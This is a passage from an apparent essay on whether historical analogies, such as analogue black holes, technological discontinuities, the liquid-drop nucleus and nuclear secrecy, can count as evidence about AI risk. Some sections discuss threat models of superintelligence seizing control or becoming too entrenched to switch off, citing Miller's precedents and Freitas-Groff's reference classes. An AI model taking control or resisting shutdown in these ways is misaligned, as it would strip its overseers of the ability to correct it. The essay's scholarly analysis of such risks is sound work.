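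Dardashti and colleagues argue that an experiment on a dumb hole can confirm that real black holes radiate. They don't think shared equations are enough, because both models leave out what happens at very small scales, where a fluid consists of atoms and nobody knows what spacetime consists of. Dardashti and colleagues therefore also rely on universality arguments, which are theoretical reasons to think that the radiation doesn't depend on these details. According to *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023), these arguments support a background assumption shared by both systems, that the effect in the simplified model also occurs in the real system. Observing the effect in the fluid then supports this assumption, and through it the claim about black holes.

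Crowther and colleagues replied in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) that nobody knows whether the framework in which Hawking derived the radiation describes real black holes. If it doesn't, a fluid that obeys the same equations tells us only about fluids. Evans and Thébault have disputed this argument. The experiments can be defended on the ground that every inference from what we have observed to what we haven't needs some assumption of this kind, but the assumption still needs support, and the fluid alone can't provide it. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) takes a middle position. If physicists lack a suitable result showing that the effect is robust, there may not yet be any example of the special kind of confirmation that Dardashti and colleagues describe. That wouldn't settle whether dumb holes give the weaker support of an ordinary analogy.

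Even defenders of this view think analogies can lend only limited support. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), Dardashti and colleagues work out how much support each new kind of experiment should add. Someone who already trusts the universality arguments should become much more confident after a second experiment in a different material, but would soon learn nothing from further ones. A sceptic would learn little from the second experiment and would need a long and varied series to gain much confidence. On plausible priors, even an extraordinarily large range of experiments would not be conclusive, because some doubt would remain about whether black holes belong with the other systems.

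The same reasoning applies to the reporting hypothesis. We would learn about AI from another thousand well-documented near misses in aviation only if we had an independent reason to think that failures in both industries follow the same pattern. One possible reason is that many accidents begin with people in an organisation ignoring a warning, and AI companies are organisations of people too. Checking that claim in hospitals and chemical plants would probably be more informative than collecting more data from airlines.

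### One case, a chosen case and a full count

How much a past case supports a hypothesis also depends on how we heard of it. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a certain pattern holds across technologies of a kind that includes AI. Before looking at any history, we give *H* a probability of 0.10. Each past case fits the pattern with probability 0.6 if *H* is true and 0.3 if *H* is false. These numbers are invented. The example also assumes that the cases are independent once we know whether *H* is true, so learning that one case fits the pattern wouldn't change the probability that another does.

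We draw one case at random, and it fits. The probability of this is 0.6 if *H* is true and 0.3 if *H* is false, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 2 gives 2 to 9, which raises the probability of *H* from 0.10 to 2/11, or about 0.18.

Suppose instead that an advocate looks through ten cases and tells us only that she has found one that fits. The chance that at least one of ten fits is 1 − 0.4¹⁰ = 0.9999 if *H* is true, and 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.972 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so the probability of *H* rises only from 0.10 to 0.103. Her report is true, but she would almost certainly have found a case that fits even if *H* were false.

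If she reports all ten cases, and six of them fit, the likelihood ratio is (0.6 / 0.3)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.7)⁴ = 6.8, and the probability of *H* rises to 0.43. If only three had fitted, *H* would have become much less probable than it was before we looked.

| What we learn | Likelihood ratio | Probability of *H* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One case drawn at random fits | 2 | 0.18 |
| At least one of ten cases fits | 1.03 | 0.103 |
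| Exactly six of ten cases fit | 6.8 | 0.43 |
| Exactly three of ten cases fit | 0.16 | 0.017 |

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the cases are independent. If the ten cases were really five pairs, in which the second industry copied the first, the six fitting cases would amount to three fitting pairs out of five. The likelihood ratio would fall to 2.6, and the probability would reach only 0.22.

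### Miller's thirteen risks

In January 2026 the economist James Miller published *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a long catalogue of historical analogies for the dangers of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He lists thirteen ways such a system could go wrong, with precedents for each. His precedents for a more capable agent taking control include Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with small forces, and the East India Company, a trading firm that ended up governing much of India. He compares a system that becomes too entrenched to switch off to banks that governments are afraid to let fail. Harvard College, which Puritans founded to train ministers, is his example of how an institution's goals can drift.

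Miller says that he chose cases in which a similar pattern had already caused serious harm. He wants to show that worries about superintelligence extend patterns that we already see, and his method is fine for that purpose. For example, Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire is enough to refute the claim that a few hundred people could never seize control of millions.

The catalogue is much weaker evidence that these outcomes are likely, because we don't know how many cases Miller could have drawn on. If a searcher can look through a hundred cases, and 30% would fit even if *H* were false, she can expect to find about thirty that fit, so presenting six is almost no evidence for *H*. Miller had all of recorded history to choose from, and he wrote the essay with extensive help from an AI system, which makes searching easy. In a comment under *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, he agreed that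 the article would have been stronger if it had included successful defences.

Including them would mean, for example, taking every small expedition that tried to conquer a much larger society in a given period and counting how many succeeded. Some results would be hard to classify. Miller presents Napoleon as someone his contemporaries could not easily stop, but notes that an enormous coalition eventually did. The researcher would have to decide in advance whether to count that as a success for Napoleon or for the defence.

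His cases may still be worth studying one at a time. He mentions that Pizarro arrived during a civil war, after disease had already weakened the population. If the conquest depended on both, anyone who uses it as an analogy for AI should say what would weaken us in a similar way.

### Counting sudden jumps in technology

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* warns that stories make poor predictions, since most are too specific to be probable and reduce a complicated world to a short chain of causes. The usual alternative is a reference class. One of the most thorough attempts to build one for AI is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts. To learn whether AI might improve in a sudden leap, the group looked at how often other technologies had done so.

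They measured each discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology was improving by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the researchers would call it a discontinuity of 95 years. They called a discontinuity substantial if it was at least 10 years, large if it was at least 100, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

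They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the length of bridges to the strength of chess programs. (A summary by Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives 37 trends.) They found 88 substantial discontinuities, of which 39 were large and only 14 were both large and robust. These 14 came from 10 events and occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest, increasing the energy per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of earlier progress. The rating of the best chess program showed no substantial discontinuity between 1984 and 2018.

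Unlike Miller, the researchers report the trends where they found no discontinuity, so we can calculate a frequency. But they didn't choose the trends at random. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and partly by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). They describe the resulting set as heavily skewed towards discontinuities, and treat their figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

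The cases aren't independent either. Several trends measure the heights of structures in slightly different ways, and the same pyramids produced a jump in more than one of them. The 32% is the share of trends with a large, robust jump at some point in the period studied, which could be centuries long. Trends averaged 0.001 such jumps a year. At that rate, a trend would have about a 2% chance of a jump in any given twenty years, which is probably closer to what someone planning for AI wants to know.

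### Rival reference classes

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere looked at 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had shown a big discontinuity. For comparison, he supposed that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That would make the figure 4 in 50, or 8%, which is a quarter of AI Impacts' 32%.

The result also depends on what we measure. AI Impacts sorted its trends by whether the quantity was one good feature of a technology, such as a ship's size, or came close to measuring its whole purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day.

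| Kind of measure | Trends | With a substantial discontinuity | With a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 81% | 69% |
| Technical feature | 8 | 50% | 38% |
| Overall performance of a product | 6 | 33% | 0% |
| Other | 8 | 13% | 13% |

Someone who thinks of AI progress as a score on a single test might start from the top row, and someone who thinks of it as the ability to do useful work might start from the third. The third row has only six trends, so its 0% doesn't mean much. Whether a trend counts as discontinuous also depends on the curve we expect steady progress to follow. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped repeatedly relative to an exponential curve, but had no substantial discontinuities relative to a hyperbolic one.

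Choosing a reference class is harder when the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence. He notes that on some accounts they are the best starting point for a forecast, even though such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. People have compared it with the arrival of human intelligence, which was a disaster for many other species, and with corporations, which have mostly left us in charge. Calculating frequencies doesn't settle which comparison to use, so we have to ask what made one case go badly and the other go well, and whether AI shares those causes. Bartha's criteria require the same inquiry for a single analogy. A forecaster can at least choose the class before knowing its frequency, and then report the frequencies for the rejected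 classes.

### "AI is different"

A count of past technologies is useful only to the extent that AI belongs with them. Suppose we think there is an even chance that it does, and that if it doesn't, our probability that the pattern holds for AI stays at 0.10. The count of six cases in ten then raises that probability to about 0.27, instead of the 0.43 we would reach if we were certain that AI belonged with them.

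In 2026 critics of arguments about AI risk complained that their opponents use this kind of doubt to dismiss every precedent. Whenever someone cites a reassuring base rate, they said, the reply is that a superintelligence would be too capable for the comparison to hold. They objected that because nobody has specified such a system in detail, their opponents can claim it differs from past technologies in whatever way they need, and no observation of today's AI could count against the claim. One answer was that some differences are obvious and relevant. For example, the fact that electricity and television never automated all mental work is poor evidence about AI, because AI has a clear way to do so and they never had one.

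The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive gradually. *AI is not normal technology* replies that a slow transformation can still be different in kind, so gradual effects don't make AI continuous with past technologies. It also calls some of Narayanan and Kapoor's comparisons twisted. segyges, by contrast, regards AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way physics and biology are, though perhaps more so.

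A difference between AI and earlier technologies can only be critical to a particular mechanism, but both sides treat "different" as a property that AI either has or lacks. One claimed difference is that AI, unlike any earlier technology, can do research. A bomb doesn't help its owner design the next bomb, whereas an AI system might help its developer build a better system, and the leading developer could then extend its lead faster than its secrets leak. That would be a critical disanalogy for the secrecy hypothesis. The same ability would not weaken the containment hypothesis, because a system that can solve problems its testers didn't foresee is, if anything, more likely to do harm outside the test.

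Someone who says AI is different should therefore say which mechanism the difference would stop. We can then check the claim about research by measuring how much AI speeds up its developers' work and whether the leading company's advantage is growing.

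## The view that analogies can justify study without raising probability

In *Analogy & Pursuitworthiness*, Nyrup (2014) takes a third view, that an analogy can be a good reason to work on a hypothesis without being a reason to believe it. On this view, a funder could be right to pay for a study of the reporting hypothesis because of what happened in aviation, even if a critic is right that aviation is no evidence about AI. Nyrup argues that neither Bartha's criteria nor Norton's facts of analogy account for this use of analogies.

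### The nucleus as a drop of water

Nyrup's main example is George Gamow's 1928 suggestion to treat the nucleus of an atom as a small drop of water. Molecules in a drop attract one another. Inside the drop these pulls cancel out, but a molecule at the surface has neighbours on only one side, and they pull it inwards. The resulting surface tension holds the drop together. Gamow assumed that something similar holds a nucleus together, and modelled the nucleus as a cluster of alpha particles, the fragments that some radioactive atoms emit, with surface tension balancing their motion.

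Gamow used the model to calculate mass defects. A nucleus weighs slightly less than its parts weigh separately, and the missing mass corresponds to the energy that binds them. His curve had roughly the same shape as the measured one, but his numbers were reasonably accurate only for the lighter elements. He suspected the error came from leaving out the electrons that physicists then believed were in the nucleus. When he tried to include them, he ran into a theoretical problem he couldn't solve, and by the summer of 1930 he was turning to other work.

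Niels Bohr and Ernest Rutherford, leading physicists of the time, had supported Gamow's work and remained interested. Rutherford wrote in 1930 that the model was "admittedly imperfect and speculative" but of much interest as the first attempt to interpret the mass defects. After the discovery of the neutron in 1932, Werner Heisenberg and Carl von Weizsäcker rebuilt the model with protons and neutrons and tried to fit the measurements better. Bohr and others used it to explain why some elements become radioactive when neutrons hit them. In their version, the neutron heats the nucleus, and particles then evaporate from it.

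In December 1938 Lise Meitner learned that two chemists in Berlin had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy. Knocking a few particles off a uranium nucleus could not produce so light an atom. Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch realised that a nucleus could stretch like a drop of liquid, narrow in the middle and split in two. In a nucleus as large as uranium's, the electrical repulsion between the protons nearly cancels the surface tension, so a small disturbance might be enough to split it. Meitner, who knew the Berlin work on mass defects, estimated how much energy the split would release. Frisch calculated the energy the two halves would gain by repelling each other. Both got about 200 million electronvolts. *The Mechanism of Nuclear Fission* (Bohr and Wheeler, 1939) developed the explanation into a detailed theory.

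When physicists took up the model, they had little reason to think it true. Gamow had good reason to suspect that his first version was wrong, because he had left out the electrons and expected them to change the result. According to Nyrup, if the resemblance to water made the model a serious possibility, that could explain why Gamow started working on it, but not why others continued. Once Gamow had a version that was consistent with quantum mechanics, that consistency showed the model was possible, and the resemblance added nothing. It is also unclear whether physicists in 1930 thought the model more probable than many others they could have tried.

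The case gives some evidence that people can reasonably work on an idea before believing it, but less evidence that the analogy was their reason for doing so. Rutherford valued the model as a first attempt to explain the measurements, and he could have valued a model with no analogy behind it for the same reason. We also hear about this case because the model succeeded. The physicists who treated atoms as tuning forks were wrong, but they could have defended their choice in much the same way.

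Norton discusses the same analogy in *The Material Theory of Induction*, but treats it as a factual claim to test. He describes how the nuclear physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences between a nucleus and a drop, then compared the model's predictions with measurements rather than weighing one list against the other. The model was poor at predicting the energy levels of excited nuclei but good at predicting when a nucleus becomes unstable. According to the model, this happens when the square of the number of protons, divided by the total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. For the common form of uranium, the figure is 92²/238, or about 36, close to the limit.

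These tests show which of the model's predictions physicists could trust. But nobody could have run them until other people had spent years developing the model, so the tests can't explain why it was reasonable to start work on it.

### What a study is worth

*A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science* gives an equation for the expected value of pursuing a hypothesis *H*. In slightly simpler notation, it is

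EU = Pr(*H*) × Σ [U(*v*, *H*) × Pr(*v* | *H*)] + Pr(not-*H*) × Σ [U(*v*, not-*H*) × Pr(*v* | not-*H*)] − *C*

Pr(*H*) is the probability, before the study, that the hypothesis is true, and Pr(not-*H*) is the probability that it is false. The researchers' verdict, *v*, may be to accept the hypothesis, reject it or remain undecided. The sum Σ is over all three verdicts.

Pr(*v* | *H*) is the chance that the study leads to verdict *v* if the hypothesis is true. For example, Pr(accept | *H*) is the chance that researchers accept a true hypothesis, while Pr(accept | not-*H*) is the chance that misleading evidence leads them to accept a false one. U(*v*, *H*) is the value of reaching that verdict when the hypothesis is true, and U(*v*, not-*H*) is its value when the hypothesis is false. A mistaken verdict can have a negative value. *C* is the time, money and effort the study takes, measured in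 the same units as the value of the verdicts.

Suppose regulators already intend to make AI companies report near misses, and we are considering a study of the reporting hypothesis. Correctly accepting the hypothesis is worth only 5 units, because the regulators would carry out their plan anyway, while correctly rejecting it is worth 10, because that could save them from building an expensive system that doesn't work.

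A true hypothesis would be hard to confirm, because severe accidents are rare and it could take years to show that they had become rarer. We therefore give the study a 0.2 chance of confirming it. A false hypothesis might be easier to expose, for instance if investigators found that near misses and accidents had different causes, so we give the study a 0.9 chance of rejecting it. The study costs 2 units, and we assign a value of zero to a wrong verdict or no verdict. We invented all these numbers.

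| Pr(*H*) | Value from correct acceptance | Value from correct rejection | Cost | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 | 2 | 3.0 |

The study is worth about twice as much if the hypothesis is improbable. Someone who learned about aviation and raised her probability of the hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.5 would have less reason to pay for this study, because she would think the regulators were less likely to be about to make a mistake.

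A higher probability makes a study more valuable only if we expect to gain more from studying a true hypothesis than a false one. Suppose we swap the numbers, so that a correct acceptance has a 0.9 chance and is worth 10, while a correct rejection has a 0.2 chance and is worth 5. The study is then worth −0.2 at probability 0.1 and 3.0 at probability 0.5. In this case, any support that aviation lends the hypothesis could make the study worth funding.

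Confirming the liquid drop model would have been a major achievement, and refuting it would not have been very interesting, but Nyrup suspects that a decisive flaw would have been easier to find than conclusive proof. We therefore can't assume that anything which made the model more probable also made it more worth pursuing. Popper preferred improbable theories because he thought evidence could refute a general theory but never give us grounds to accept one. The equation implies the same preference if the chance of acceptance is always zero, since all the value then comes from rejecting false theories.

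Treating mistakes as harmless overstates a study's value. If our study wrongly rejected a true reporting hypothesis three times in ten, and each such mistake did 10 units of harm, the study's value when the hypothesis has a probability of 0.5 would fall from 3.0 to 1.5. Nobody knows these quantities precisely, and Nyrup doesn't claim that scientists make such calculations or would always do better if they did. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, also recommend weighing drawbacks against benefits, but they expect this to produce a reasoned judgement, usually not a number. The equation can still show which of these quantities an argument for a study depends on.

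### What an analogy can change

An analogy can affect the value of a study through any term in the equation. Campbell, an early defender of analogies, was mainly interested in the value of a correct acceptance. In 1920 he argued that theories based on mechanical analogies are more likely to be false than laws that extend observed regularities. He also thought it as absurd to call analogy an aid to inventing theories as to call melody an aid to composing sonatas. He wrote that it is never difficult to find a theory that fits the known laws, but it is difficult to find one that also displays the right analogy.

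Campbell valued such theories partly because they could unify parts of physics that had seemed separate. If a gas consists of molecules that collide like billiard balls, the same laws of motion cover both heat and momentum. He said we have to balance the value of such a discovery against the chance of error. A physicist could therefore think that an analogy made a theory both less likely to be true and more worth testing.

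Nyrup accepts this explanation for the billiard balls but not for the liquid drop, because physicists knew that the details of the two explanations would be very different. Gamow took a method from the drop. Physicists already understood how surface tension works and how a drop vibrates, so they could adapt existing techniques to the nucleus, which is usually quicker than inventing new ones.

They would also understand the results more easily. Nyrup borrows the philosopher Michael Strevens's distinction between understanding a theory and using it to understand the world. A historian can understand the old theory that heat is a fluid and explain what it implies about a cooling kettle, even though no such fluid exists. Scientists need to understand a theory in this way before they can use it to understand anything else. Meitner and Frisch knew the drop model well enough to apply it to a surprising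 result during a walk. It isn't clear from Frisch's recollections that they deliberately chose it to save effort. They may have thought of it simply because others had spent a decade working on it.

Researchers who study the reporting hypothesis could use aviation in all these ways. If reporting works in AI for the same reason as in aviation, the finding would be part of a general account of how industries learn from failure, and researchers might then examine other aviation practices too. Correctly accepting the hypothesis would therefore be more valuable.

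The researchers could also borrow aviation's categories and sort AI incidents by whether equipment, an operator or a procedure failed, by how close the incident came to causing harm, and by what stopped it. They could then check whether the causes of near misses also appear in severe accidents. Or they could compare accident rates before and after companies begin reporting, using companies that haven't started as controls. These designs could improve the chance of a correct verdict. They would also save money, since the researchers wouldn't have to develop every form and definition from scratch.

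We can see how much this might matter by returning to the study worth 3.0 and keeping the probability of the reporting hypothesis at 0.5.

| What changes | Value of the study |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 |
| A correct acceptance is worth 15 instead of 5 | 4.0 |
| The chance of correctly accepting a true hypothesis is 0.6 instead of 0.2 | 4.0 |
| The study costs 1 instead of 2 | 4.0 |
| All of these | 8.0 |

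Each change adds 1 unit alone, but together they add 5, because a better method is worth more when the answer matters more. With all of them, the study is worth 8 units whether the probability is 0.1 or 0.5, because a true hypothesis now yields 0.6 × 15 = 9 units on average and a false one yields 0.9 × 10 = 9. Particle physicists were in a similar position with the Higgs boson. As Duerr and Fischer describe, from the 1980s until the discovery in 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from collision experiments whether the results confirmed the particle or excluded it.

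A borrowed method can also fail. If investigators usually can't trace an AI system's failure to its cause, classifying failures by cause will be of little use. It may do harm if investigators put every failure they don't understand under "operator error" and conclude that near misses and severe accidents share a cause. Before relying on the method, researchers need some evidence that it works for AI. They might have two investigators independently classify the same twenty incidents and check whether the classifications match.

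That evidence would also bear on the reporting hypothesis, because reporting can prevent accidents only if investigators can find causes that companies can remove. A successful trial would make the hypothesis both easier to study and somewhat more probable. Nyrup is right that these effects are separate, but the same facts about AI could produce both, and those facts would come from the trial rather than from aviation.

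### Whether some support is still necessary

A defender of the second view might object that a hypothesis with almost no chance of being true is rarely worth studying, so someone who recommends studying it must already think it has some support. If that support comes from the analogy, Nyrup's account depends on the view it was meant to replace.

Nyrup replies that the necessary support can be very small, citing the "fifth force" as an example. In the late 1980s physicists tested the idea that there was an additional force about 1% as strong as gravity, with a range of about 100 metres. By the end of 1990 they considered it refuted, but some continued the experiments because they already had the apparatus, hoped to improve their techniques, and would have found an unexplained anomaly very interesting. Even if they were now looking for any departure from the law of gravity over short distances,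 rather than testing the fifth force, they needed no special argument for such a departure, only the fact that earlier results had not ruled it out.

Researchers can also work on a theory they know or suspect to be false, hoping to turn it into a better one, as they did with Gamow's. In such a case, the work must have some chance of leading to a correct explanation, even if the theory itself has no chance of being true.

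It is equally pointless to test a hypothesis that is certainly true, because we already know the answer. But our invented example seems to justify pointless studies. If the reporting hypothesis had a probability of zero, studying it would still be worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 units. Nyrup avoids this by valuing each verdict as a change from what researchers currently accept. If they have already rejected a hypothesis, rejecting it again is worth nothing, so only an unexpected acceptance could make the study worthwhile.

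Suppose that such an acceptance would be worth 1,000 units, that the study has a 0.2 chance of achieving it if the hypothesis is true, and that the cost is still 2. The study is worth doing if the probability of the hypothesis is above 1 in 100. At a probability of 1 in 100,000, the discovery would have to be worth a million units. So the objection is correct about hypotheses that researchers already reject, but how much support they need depends on the study's cost and what is at stake. Someone who wants money for an improbable idea can easily abuse the equation by claiming that the stakes are enormous, so estimates of value need as much scrutiny as estimates of probability.

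The secrecy, reporting and containment hypotheses are plausible enough to consider even without historical evidence. Employees change jobs and take what they know with them, organisations sometimes learn from mistakes, and software tests sometimes affect systems outside the test. Someone who knows only this can treat all three hypotheses as open questions, then use history to decide what to study and how.

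When an idea is more unusual, the analogy may have to provide the initial support. Before Franklin's time, someone who had never noticed that lightning resembles laboratory sparks would have had little reason to put up a metal rod in a thunderstorm.

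## What nuclear history has been used to suggest about AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for regulating AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Others have called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Nuclear history is one of the most popular sources of analogies with AI, and researchers have drawn many different lessons from it.

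*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that are mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz searched two databases of scholarly articles, a preprint server and the web for English-language texts that mentioned both AI and nuclear terms such as "nonproliferation", and she followed up the works they cited. She left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or argued only for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI weapons.

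She sorted the 43 by the problem they address. Some examine how scientists and governments tried to control nuclear technology in its first years. Others are about strategy between rival states, about international institutions and treaties, or about safety regulation within one country.

Because of these rules, the review can't show how often such lessons are right. A historian who concluded that the history of the bomb has no lessons for AI would probably have made no recommendation, so Hatz would have excluded her work. Agreement among the 43 is also weak evidence, since many of them discuss the same few events rather than separate cases.

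Hatz's main finding is that many authors use the analogy in ways that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. Some borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. Others look to the history for warnings about what fails. Still others use it to widen the range of policies people will discuss. American officials once seriously proposed putting atomic energy under an international body, so a similar proposal for AI may seem less absurd.

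Someone who thinks that analogies supply only questions could accept the borrowed concepts and the bold proposals, because neither is evidence about AI. But a warning is a claim about AI and needs support. Sometimes a difference between the technologies provides that support. Inspectors can't account for software the way they account for uranium, so copying the IAEA may not work, and Hatz is right that we learn this from the difference itself. But an argument that a policy will fail with AI because it failed with nuclear weapons requires that whatever caused the first failure also be present in AI. The argument for the secrecy hypothesis has this form, so it does depend on similarity.

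### Szilárd's attempts to stop publication

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before fission was discovered. If a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom, and the reaction would multiply. He patented the idea in 1934 and tried to get the British military to keep the patent secret. The War Office turned him down, but the Admiralty accepted it in 1936 (AI Impacts, *Examples of early action on risks*, 2016). In 1935 he also suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), which draws on the physicists' papers and on interviews, reports that leading British physicists considered his reaction unworkable, which it was in the form he then had in mind, and that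 they found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

In New York in January 1939, Szilárd heard about fission and asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilárd recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that they both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

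In March, physicists at Columbia found that a uranium atom releases about two neutrons when it splits. They had already sent their papers to a journal, but Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay printing. Szilárd and his friends then proposed the same arrangement to other laboratories. Scientists would submit papers to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would hold them back and only cooperating laboratories would receive copies. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival American group agreed to cooperate.

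The French team, led by Frédéric Joliot, refused, and this defeated the plan even though most of the laboratories involved were ready to follow it. Joliot believed in open science, and his team thought a bomb was many years away. They expected somebody to break the agreement, and feared they would then lose both the credit and the money for further research. They had also seen a press report which wrongly implied that the Americans had already published the discovery. After the refusal the Columbia group released its own papers, and on 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany quickly alerted their governments.

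Szilárd had more success in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite, a form of carbon, to slow its neutrons and split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish, but he kept the result secret after a senior colleague asked too. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned instead to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

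Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in an American journal in 1940, and that the countries that could have used it apparently didn't notice. So the Germans might also have overlooked Fermi's paper if it had been published, though his name would have made it harder to miss.

By that summer the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee held back the sensitive ones, and the government took no part.

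Katja Grace studied Szilárd's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. She wanted to know whether he had, as people claimed, foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions, which nobody had separately vetted. She found that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. Szilárd's later campaign kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project, but that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons, so the delay may not have mattered much. The letter about atomic bombs that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt led to a committee, but the committee doesn't appear to be why the American programme later sped up.

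This part of the history doesn't support the secrecy hypothesis. Germany, the rival Szilárd feared most, never caught up. Secrecy may have had little to do with that, but anyone who mentions only the Soviet spies leaves out a case in which the leader stayed ahead.

### What the Soviet spies obtained

In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave the Soviets a summary of the MAUD report, a British study that had concluded about two months earlier that an atomic bomb was feasible. Ord thinks the Soviets may have had the summary slightly before American scientists saw the findings. In March 1943 the Soviets learned from other secret material that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, which is much easier to purify than the uranium needed for a bomb.

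Soviet spies also worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Americans designed their bombs. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass supplied details of the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. By one Soviet estimate, the spies delivered 10,000 typewritten pages in all.

Some secrets leaked without spies. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that prominent physicists had stopped publishing in American journals, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. In August 1945 the American government released an official report on the project that was supposed to leave out the key details. The second version omitted a sentence from the first about reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can stop a reactor. Soviet readers compared the two and realised that the problem was important.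 The bombing of Hiroshima had by then revealed one of the biggest secrets, that such a weapon was possible.

Ord reports that historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years in building their first atomic bomb, though nobody can know for sure. The Soviets tested that bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. If the estimate is right, they would have taken five or six years without spying, so spying shortened the American lead by between a fifth and a third.

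### From Los Alamos to AI

Ord uses this history to argue against building powerful AI first and working out how to control it only just before it reaches general intelligence. He thinks that even if a group were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. Rivals would be only just behind, leaving almost no time for work on safety and control. He concludes that this work has to happen alongside the rest of AI research.

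The history supports the first part of this argument better than the second. Important ideas did leak from a project with strong security and the resources of a government at war. But rivals didn't catch up as soon as they had the ideas. The Soviets had very detailed information on the implosion bomb by October 1945 and still took almost four more years to test one. Scientific work made up only 8% of the cost of the Manhattan Project. About 80% went on Oak Ridge and Hanford, which mainly produced the uranium and plutonium, and rivals couldn't get those materials from stolen documents.

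Ord also lists when each of the first five nuclear powers developed its weapons. These are the delays in years, counted from the American dates.

| | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 4 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Fusion bomb | 1 | 5 | 16 | 15 |

A leader who needs time for safety work has to stay ahead of every rival, so only the shortest delay matters. For the fusion bomb, that was one year, or three if we exclude a 1953 Soviet test that got most of its power from fission. These delays depended not only on secrecy but also on when each government decided to build a bomb and how much it was willing to spend.

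Even if we accept the estimate of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union, we can apply it to AI in more than one way. Suppose a leading AI developer would have a 12-month lead if nothing leaked. If leaks shorten that lead by the same proportion as they shortened the United States' lead, 8 to 10 months remain. If leaks instead save its rival the same amount of time, one to two years, no lead remains. The nuclear case gives us no reason to prefer either calculation. We also can't learn from it how long AI safety work would take. The bomb's designers checked that it would not ignite the atmosphere, but that was a much narrower problem.

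Several differences between AI and nuclear technology make the secrecy hypothesis more likely to be true of AI. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that private companies are developing most AI, and that knowledge of it is more public and international than nuclear knowledge was. Ord expects companies in peacetime to find it harder to keep secrets than governments did in wartime. The release of a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model does, may be a more important difference. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues' observation that such a release has no direct nuclear parallel. A rival with the weights and enough chips could run the model without having to train one.

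Other differences count against the hypothesis. The Soviet Union was an American ally for most of the war, and some of the stolen documents left from the same airfield as official aid. The Soviets could also recruit from a large communist movement. By one estimate, about 150 people belonged to communist cells at the University of Cambridge alone, and Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money. No other country's spies did nearly as well. Ord partly accepts this objection, but guesses that spying will remain very effective, and suggests that a belief in openness might lead people to leak AI secrets, as communism led people to leak nuclear secrets. AI may also speed up its developer's own research, which would weaken the hypothesis.

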